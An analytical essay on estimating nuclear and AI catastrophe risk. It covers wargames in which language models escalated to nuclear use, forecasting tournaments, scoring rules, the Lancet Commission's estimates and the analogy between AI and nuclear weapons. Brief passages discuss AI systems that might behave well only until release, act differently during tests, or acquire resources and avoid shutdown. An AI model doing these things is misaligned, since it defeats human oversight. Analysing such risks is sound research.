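Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the same crisis game with 580 players, many with experience in government, the military or industry, who made decisions in small teams. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable to such an attack, some learned both, and some learned neither.

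Schneider and colleagues saw no immediate push towards a first strike by teams that doubted their own command systems, although many strategists had feared that a government in that position would strike before it lost the ability to. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams with vulnerable command systems were more inclined to give commanders advance authority to launch, or to automate the response, which makes an accidental launch more likely. An analyst who drew an event tree before these games might have included a first strike by a government that doubted its command system but omitted an attack by one that trusted its cyber weapon too much.

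### Language models as players

Language models can play a crisis game hundreds of times at little cost. Their choices are evidence of how the models behave, which matters because governments may use models to draft options and advice. Those choices do not show what a human leader would do.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranked from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, truthfully or not. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, the use of smaller weapons on or near the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. Payne ranks that threat above tactical use and counts games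 that passed a level as having reached it, so the 95% may include games in which a model made the larger threat without using a weapon.

| Model | Reached tactical use or higher | Reached strategic threats or higher | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full strategic war occurred three times, always in scenarios with a deadline. Gemini chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random rule that Payne had written to imitate accidents raised it to full strategic war. Twelve of the 21 games had deadlines. If deadlines had no effect, there would still be a 17% chance that all three cases fell in those twelve games, even if each case came from a separate game.

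The rest of GPT-5.2's play provides better evidence that deadlines matter. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's story. Some of the stories encouraged risk-taking in other ways. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model's boasts of unpredictability may therefore reflect the role it was given.

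No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions and found a very different rate of nuclear use. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and a nuclear threat 8% to 22% of the time.

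Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because each game includes many choices. A game in Payne's study had about 31, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap must come from differences in design, such as the models, the scenarios, an opponent who retaliates and an escalation ladder with many nuclear options. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so describing even one model as cautious or aggressive requires saying what game it was playing.

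The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In the same scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% of the time when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues cannot tell whether this difference reflects real differences in strategy or what the models absorbed in training, so the 31% is not reliable evidence of how North Korea would act.

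Neither study had human players for comparison. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to summaries by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, and the models of that time are now far out of date, so the study is useful mainly as an example of the comparison that the newer studies lack.

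Models can also be tested against real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) asked models 42 questions about the war that the United States and Israel began with Iran in February 2026, giving them only the news available at each point. The models did better on economics and logistics than on political signals among many governments. A nuclear crisis depends largely on such signals, so the result is a reason for caution about using models to stand in for leaders.

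### From the game to a real crisis

Paid survey respondents do not face the consequences of a real nuclear war, which could bias the results either way. They may choose an attack more readily because nobody will die, but they may also be calmer than an exhausted leader who believes that missiles are coming, and so less likely to attack. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and experimenters cannot ethically reproduce that kind of fear.

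Another objection, from Gelpi and Assaf (2020), is that surveys on the nuclear taboo use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using statements Donald Trump had actually made about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence from such experiments "impressive, if contested" but argues that weak theory limits what it can explain about the past and future of nuclear non-use. One reason to take this seriously is that a norm can work through allies, officers and officials who would resist an order, and surveys that question people one at a time do not capture that resistance.

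Designers also decide what players can do. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions and reran them, models chose it in 19% of the answers on escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached. Human leaders invent options too. Kennedy's advisers spent much of the Cuban missile crisis looking for something between an air strike and doing nothing, and a game that offered only those two would have missed the naval blockade he chose.

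The share of games that end in nuclear war also depends on where designers start them. A game about nuclear decisions is of little use if no player ever faces one, so designers begin it deep in a crisis that real governments might have avoided. To turn the share into a probability, we would need to know how often real leaders use nuclear weapons in situations where players do. Weather forecasters can learn this kind of correction by comparing hundreds of forecasts with the rain that followed, but only one government has used nuclear weapons, in one war, against an enemy that had none.

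History can at least rule out the crudest reading of the games, which is that human leaders would use nuclear weapons in 95% of serious crises. At that rate, the chance of getting through three such crises without nuclear use would be about 1 in 8,000.

Comparing two versions of a game is safer, provided the artificial setting distorts both in much the same way. Suppose that teams order a launch in 40% of games when they have ten minutes to decide and in 20% when they have thirty. The true chances might be 0.4% and 0.2%, or lower, but more time would still halve the risk. Decision time was a major uncertainty in Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, so this comparison is worth making. If real leaders froze under pressure and players did not, however, the ratio would be wrong as well as the percentages.

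Some teams in Schneider's games attacked nuclear forces because they trusted a cyber weapon, which shows that reasonable people can persuade themselves to make such an attack. One such game is enough for an analyst to add this unexpected path to an event tree, but not to assign it a probability.

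## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Wargames cannot supply a probability, so governments and researchers who want one usually ask well-informed people how likely they think an event is. Some are specialists in the subject, and others are superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The two groups often disagree about catastrophes, and it is hard to tell which to believe.

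### Odds from inside a crisis

President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war in October 1962 were between one in three and even. He was judging the chance of war once the crisis had begun, not in an ordinary year, and he did not specify nuclear war. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sat in the same meetings and later put the risk of nuclear war at about 1 in 100. The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about who was right. It had a 50 to 67% chance on Kennedy's figures and 99% on Bundy's, so it favours Bundy by a factor of two at most.

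American officials made a similar estimate in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine. Two published accounts give different conditions for it. David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the CIA put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% or more if Ukrainian troops broke through in the south and looked able to retake Crimea. In his book *War* (2024), Bob Woodward connects a 50% estimate with the possible encirclement of about 30,000 Russian soldiers at Kherson. Neither condition was met, because Ukraine did not threaten to retake Crimea and the Russians withdrew from Kherson across the Dnipro river in November. The absence of a nuclear strike is therefore no evidence against the 50%. Nor was 50% the overall risk of nuclear use. If a Ukrainian breakthrough had a 10% chance, for example, it would have added 5 percentage points to that risk.

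### Surveys and tournaments

In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and security for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20% and the average was 29%. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack. No attack occurred in those ten years, an outcome that had an 80% chance if the median was right.

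The most elaborate exercise so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous. Eighty specialists and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with financial incentives. The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

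| Event by 2100 | Median of superforecasters | Median of specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and about seven for nuclear extinction. Their estimates for AI differed by a factor of nearly six even for catastrophe. Opinions also varied within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Very few participants changed their minds during the tournament.

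The format of a question can change a forecast far more than the choice of group does. When the organisers asked people outside the tournament for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Specialists who work with probabilities are probably less affected by question format, but they may not be immune.

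The institute and Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to prevent nuclear use, later ran a study that covered only nuclear risk. Over 150 nuclear specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined this time as one killing more than 10 million people. PAX sapiens' *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) gives a median of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The experts' yearly figure for all nuclear catastrophes is about a quarter of the 0.9% median that Barrett and colleagues' fault tree gave for mistaken launches between the United States and Russia alone.

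The participants considered tension between Russia and NATO the most likely source of such a catastrophe. In conditional forecasts, they judged that six policies, including a secure network for communication in a crisis, would together halve the risk. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high an estimate of the risk could still accept that the policies would halve it.

In a Delphi study, participants answer a set of questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds. Participants' answers may converge because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be in the first.

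### The Lancet Commission's numbers

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published estimates for 17 threats, from smoking and obesity to nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. It judged that only the last two could cause human extinction by 2100. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes its unit of comparison, the disability-adjusted life-year or DALY, which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For each threat, the commissioners estimated

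avoidable loss = expected DALYs in a plausible worst scenario − expected DALYs in a plausible best scenario

and added up the difference from 2025 to 2100. This avoids an ambiguity in many forecasts of catastrophe, which silently include whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take.

The commissioners could project threats like obesity from decades of health records. No global AI disaster has ever happened, so they turned to specialists and superforecasters, according to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026). For nuclear war, there was at least a record of incidents. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Such a list doesn't show how likely each incident was to end in war, so someone still had to judge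 that.

The Commission estimated that action against nuclear conflict could save about 9.35 billion healthy years and 133 million lives, according to Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana*. The figure for AI was about 10.4 billion healthy years. Both are several times the 1.89 billion for limiting global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. But CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports "wide divergence" among the forecasters on AI, and giving that estimate to three significant figures makes it look more certain than it is.

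The expected benefit of preventing extinction depends heavily on whose forecast is used. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would deprive 8 billion people of 40 healthy years each, or 320 billion in all. If good policy could remove a 3% risk of extinction, the AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament, it would save an expected 9.6 billion healthy years. If the risk were only 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, removing it would save 1.2 billion. The first figure is close to the Commission's, while the second is barely above the one billion that the Commission required of the other 15 threats.

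In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray, the Commission's co-chair, says it probably does not matter whether the risk of extinction is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these would be a reason to take it seriously. He is right if the only decision is whether to take the risk seriously. But when deciding how to divide spending between AI and antibiotics, a tenfold difference in the probability means a tenfold difference in the expected benefit. Infobae reports that the Commission does not want readers to treat its figures as a ranking or as predictions. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow when the figures are all in the same unit.

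A forecast's label can also mislead. The Commission's "malicious use" category includes losing control of autonomous AI systems whose goals have drifted, which need not involve malice. Threats that forecasters aren't asked about get no estimate. In CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, Murray explains that the Commission excluded meteors and thought it too early to include mirror life, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror-image molecules and that immune systems might have no defence against.

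### How to score a forecast

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have done well under a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise.

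Both rules reward honesty. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a Brier score of

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 10% or 50% can expect 0.25. No other answer does as well on average as the true probability.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecast can be unlucky. The median forecaster in Lugar's survey, at 20%, received a Brier score of 0.04, and a 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001. Lower scores are better, but the 1% forecast would probably have scored better even if the true chance had been 20%, because no attack was the more likely outcome either way. Skill can be judged only over many forecasts, as luck averages out.

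### The hundred million forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that luck never averages out for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F, who is better by design, gets the better score.

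Their answer is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, the two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below it. On those events, F's average advantage in the logarithmic score is proportional to ε, so across all events it is proportional to ε². The random variation in scores does not shrink with ε. An average over *N* forecasts has a random error proportional to 1/√*N*, and this error has to be smaller than ε²:

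1/√*N* < ε², so *N* > 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

With the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to ε³ and the requirement becomes 1/ε⁶. These orders of magnitude leave out constant factors, and including them raises the first figure to about two billion.

The number is so large partly because F and G forecast different events. G might get lucky on ordinary questions about elections or inflation, and that luck outweighs the tiny difference on rare events. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores on everything above 1% are identical and the luck cancels. By the same method, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough, only about 1,000 of them about events with a true probability below 1%. A tournament organiser who asked only those 1,000 questions could expect about five of the events to happen, whereas G's forecasts implied at least ten.

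Researchers can detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks only by asking a great many questions about such risks, and they need more questions as the probabilities fall. If each event has a true probability of 1 in a million, it takes about 3,000 questions without a single occurrence to discredit a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000.

A bigger difficulty is that the 1,000 questions would have to be about events such as coups, storms or bankruptcies, since nobody can ask 1,000 questions about human extinction and wait for the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. That record would not persuade anyone that the aliens were coming. They think extinction from AI is just as different from the questions on which superforecasters proved themselves.

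They also suspect that forecasts of extinction from AI are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may also raise forecasts, because it gives an infinite penalty to someone who forecasts 0% for an event that then happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to stay on the high side. Someone who gives equal weight to 1% and 0.01% should report the average, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure. The average is the right credence to use in weighing a precaution, so reporting it is not an error.

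Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want governments to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This may be a good rule for policy, but it is not evidence that the estimates are too high.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results for 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions, which could be scored because they were about the next few years. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters did so by more. They gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Two systems reached it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters gave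 the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%.

This weakens an argument for preferring the lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if we trust any of the tournament's figures for extinction, we should trust the forecasting experts', since earlier research found that they do better than specialists, but they did not do better on these questions. Still, a specialist could be right about how fast AI improves and badly wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so an outsider could not have used track records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

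Forecasts may become less accurate over long periods, even on more familiar subjects. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly and involve few events, so nobody could have guessed from the type of question alone where expertise would help.

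Crowds of forecasters can also be slow on shorter questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast moved in the right direction, and faster than many commentators did, but the first two figures have Brier scores of 0.44 and 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Forecasters could see troops on a known border, and the question resolved within weeks. No one forecasting a catastrophe in 2100 has conditions nearly that good.

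### Scoring forecasters against each other

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to work hard and look for the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

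Unlike an unpaid survey, the method gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that will not be resolved in their lifetimes. But it rewards agreement, which leads to accurate forecasts only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does for AI, because there is so little evidence to find. They add that forecasters can now easily copy the published medians. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.3% but expects a panel to repeat the published 3% will earn more by saying 3%. The estimates in a second tournament could therefore move closer together even if no one had learned anything about the risk.

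### Why state a number at all?

Defenders of these forecasts argue that numbers make disagreements visible, without claiming that anyone knows the risk to within a factor of two. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer reported that when 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases such as "probable" and "unlikely", their figures for the same phrase varied widely. One person who calls a risk "low" may mean 5%, while another means one in a million. But numbers do not remove every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower.

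Another defence is that forecasters who disagree about 2100 also disagree about events that will resolve much sooner. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down a national power grid within five years, and a worried forecaster gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the odds shift by a factor of 80 towards the worried forecaster's view of AI. If it does not, they shift by a factor of about 5 towards the sceptic's. Giving numbers commits both forecasters in advance in a way that speaking of "serious concerns" does not.

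The weak point in using early questions is their link to the final one. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI, whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and sceptics, whose median was 0.12%. It asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. The best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of their disagreement came from general views about how quickly the world changes and how well societies adapt.

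Questions that resolve cleanly can also be too narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which they think is a poor guide to how AI will affect the world. They favour forecasting how AI will spread through the labour market or how much militaries will spend on it. Such forecasts would give forecasters a relevant track record, though not one in predicting extinction.

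The last defence is that decisions imply probabilities, as the choice of a missile alert level does. If a government concerned only with money refuses to spend a billion dollars a year to remove the risk of a ten-trillion-dollar disaster, it is acting as if the annual risk were below 1 in 10,000. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Where such policies exist, nobody needs to settle on a number. But they do not exist for every choice. A government cannot both restrict AI development and leave it alone, or keep its missiles on high alert and take them off.

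Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development and argue that restrictions would probably increase the risk. They only need to show that the risk would rise, without putting a number on it, which can make the claim easier to defend. But they need evidence other than the unreliability of the forecasts, which is no more a reason to expect restrictions to backfire than to expect them to work.

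## Where the comparison between AI and nuclear war holds and fails

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, so people often judge the risk by comparing AI with something more familiar. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people make this comparison only to argue that AI risk should be taken seriously, while others use it to argue for copying nuclear treaties. The second argument requires the two dangers to be more alike.

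### When an analogy supports its conclusion

An argument by analogy takes two cases that share some features and concludes that a further feature of one, the source, also belongs to the other, the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an analogy that may provide very weak support.

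An argument from analogy can be stronger when the two cases are less alike. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. The argument works better for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though ancient Mars was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy between a familiar case, the source, and a less familiar one, the target. The two must have observable similarities. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. And the target must not have been shown to lack an essential property or cause of the source. These conditions are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning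 shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction, but he was right, and he could propose an experiment to test the idea.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, argues that a good analogy must state a clear relationship that could also hold in other cases. The shared features must be connected to the inferred feature in the source case, and no known difference may break that connection in the target case. Other differences do not matter, however many there are.

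Nuclear weapons and AI have both frightened some of the scientists who developed them. That fear may be worth considering as expert opinion, but it isn't what makes nuclear weapons dangerous, so the similarity is no further evidence that AI is dangerous. Competition between governments is a more useful similarity because it led the United States and the Soviet Union to build large arsenals and keep them on alert.

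People can use an analogy to argue that a conclusion is probable, or only that it deserves investigation. Darwin wrote that the comparison with animal breeding helped make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough for him to test the idea against the facts. Easwaran, in a review also titled *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, so people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well.

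### Three uses of the comparison

People compare AI to nuclear war to argue that an untested risk can deserve attention, that the risk from AI is about as large as the risk from nuclear war, or that policies for nuclear weapons would work for AI.

Nobody has tested a full-scale nuclear war, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should ignore the possibility. This example refutes the general rule that we should ignore any catastrophe nobody has tested, even if AI resembles nuclear weapons in no other way. But it is not evidence that an AI catastrophe is more probable, since someone who feared an alien invasion could make the same argument.

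To conclude that the two risks are similar in size, we would need to show that whatever makes nuclear war likely or deadly has a counterpart in AI. We would also need to specify whether we mean the risk of mass death or of extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. One possible reason is that a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out, leaving the survivors to face cold and hunger, while a hostile AI system might keep attacking them. The 2023 statement does not compare the sizes of the two risks, and both can be global priorities without being equal.

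A policy borrowed from nuclear weapons has to work for AI for the same reason it worked for them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites for materials that are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. An agency that inspected AI would need something comparable to look for.

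### Experiments that nobody should run

People disagree about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Some believe instead that a sufficiently intelligent system would come to value human beings. An experiment that seems safe to them could seem potentially catastrophic to someone who accepts the thesis.

A simple experiment could show that an AI system can be good at a task without valuing people. A programmer could train a simulated taxi with rewards for fast trips and no penalty for hitting pedestrians. The taxi should learn to run them over whenever that saves time. But the result would not show what a far more intelligent system would value, or whether a company would release a system that behaved this way. Companies try to remove bad behaviour in training, though a capable enough system might behave well only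 until its release.

People who worry about AI therefore say there are some experiments nobody should run. They compare researchers to two thirsty hikers who see a stream on the far side of a minefield. One looks for the mines by walking and is killed. The other stays put to reason out a safe path and dies of thirst. A better plan is to put a metal detector on a stick, with a longer stick for bigger mines.

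Sceptics reply that nobody has demonstrated the danger in the case of AI. They also reject nuclear war as a precedent for fearing something untested, because governments tested nearly every part of it and bombed two cities. On this view, people have evidence for fearing nuclear war but no comparable evidence for fearing AI.

Some experiments should never be run, since what people would learn may not be worth the harm they risk. Someone who opposes a particular AI experiment on these grounds still has to explain how it could go wrong and why a smaller experiment would not be safer. Before the Trinity test, physicists' worst fear was that the atmosphere would ignite, which was precise enough for Hans Bethe to check with a calculation.

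The sceptics are right that most of the parts of nuclear war have been tested, but the tests are evidence of how severe a war would be, not how likely it is. Governments would have carried out much the same 2,000 test explosions whether the annual risk of war was 0.1% or 1%, so the tests give little reason to prefer one figure to the other. The tests may even have reduced the risk, since leaders who have seen what a hydrogen bomb does have more reason to avoid a war.

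The tests also show only that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, not that it could end humanity, as people claim AI could. The claim that nuclear war could cause extinction relies on untested models of soot, harvests and social collapse, so the evidence for it is less different from the evidence about AI than the sceptics suggest. The evidence differs much more for smaller disasters, because we know how a nuclear weapon would destroy a city, but people still disagree about how an AI system could kill a million people.

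### What physicists knew in 1943

In 1943 nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon, so a sceptic could have made the same complaint about the bomb. But physicists already knew how it would work. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases about 200 MeV of energy and two or three more neutrons. If two of those neutrons split further nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and each step takes about a hundredth of a microsecond. After 80 doublings the total is

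2⁸¹ − 1 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions

A chain reaction can split nearly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second, releasing about as much energy as 18,000 tonnes of TNT. Physicists also had a working reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had started the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

A careful person who knew all this could have been fairly confident that a bomb was physically possible and that one bomb could destroy a city. They would have been much less sure whether factories could produce enough uranium-235 or plutonium, or how much of it would split before the bomb blew itself apart. Just before the Trinity test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos bet on yields ranging from zero to 45 kilotons, and the actual yield was between 20 and 25.

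The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, came only three weeks before Hiroshima, so anyone who waited for an explosion before taking the bomb seriously would have waited until then. Trinity tested a plutonium device, whereas the Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a simpler design that nobody had ever exploded. Its designers were confident enough from calculations and tests of the parts. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, had told the president, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, which were the wrong reference class.

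People could also have been too alarmed about nuclear weapons. Someone in 1943 could have claimed to know that a teraton bomb, with the energy of a trillion tonnes of TNT, would arrive by 1949. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 1961, released about 50 megatons. That is 20,000 times less than a teraton, though more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Sceptics about AI use this example to argue that progress levels off, but designers stopped there because armed forces had little use for anything bigger, not because they had reached a physical limit.

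| Fear | What happened |
|---|---|
| One bomb could destroy a city | Right, in 1945 |
| A fusion bomb could be far more powerful | Right, in 1952 |
| Other governments would soon build bombs | Right, from 1949 |
| An explosion could ignite the atmosphere | Wrong |
| Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb | Wrong; it never had a working reactor |

Physicists could use fission theory to predict well how bombs would work, but not what governments would do with them. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow warned that, without an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, some bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Governments agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, but their arsenals kept growing, yet nobody used a bomb in war in the ten years after his warning.

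No theory of AI catastrophe is as precise as the theory of fission. Scaling laws relate the computing power used to train a language model to how well it predicts text, so developers can forecast that one measure of performance before training. But they cannot calculate when a system would become dangerous in the way that physicists can calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. The usual argument for catastrophe is that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This argument describes a possible mechanism, but nobody can use it to work out how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or how strongly it would pursue its goal.

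In this respect AI today is more like nuclear physics in 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He later tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace, in a study Hatz cites, judged that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. In another respect AI is much further along than nuclear physics was in 1943, because people already use it all over the world. The comparison with Fermi's reactor is difficult because the reactor ran on the process that would make a bomb explode, while people disagree about whether today's AI systems already have the tendencies that would make a more capable one catastrophic.

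### Seven points of comparison

| | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Well understood for blast, heat and radiation; disputed for nuclear winter | Several proposals, including deliberate misuse and systems with harmful goals; no agreed theory |
| Tested parts | Warheads, missiles and warning systems | Abilities and behaviour of existing systems, but not of the future ones that people fear most |
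| Record of use | Two cities in 1945, none since | Widespread everyday use; no global catastrophe |
| Near misses | Many false alarms and crises; historians dispute how close they came | Smaller incidents; no agreed way to judge how close they came |
| Who decides | A few national leaders, and officers who might act without orders | Companies, governments and users, and perhaps the system itself |
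| Whether the hazard adapts | Weapons do not, but opposing governments do | A system might, for example by behaving differently during a test |
| Whether people can approach it in stages | Yes for reactors and bombs; much less so for war | Yes, if danger grows gradually and tests can detect it |

Fermi's reactor shows what a good staged approach looks like. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. While *k* is below 1, a chain reaction dies out, but each fission from an outside source still leads to a total of

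1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

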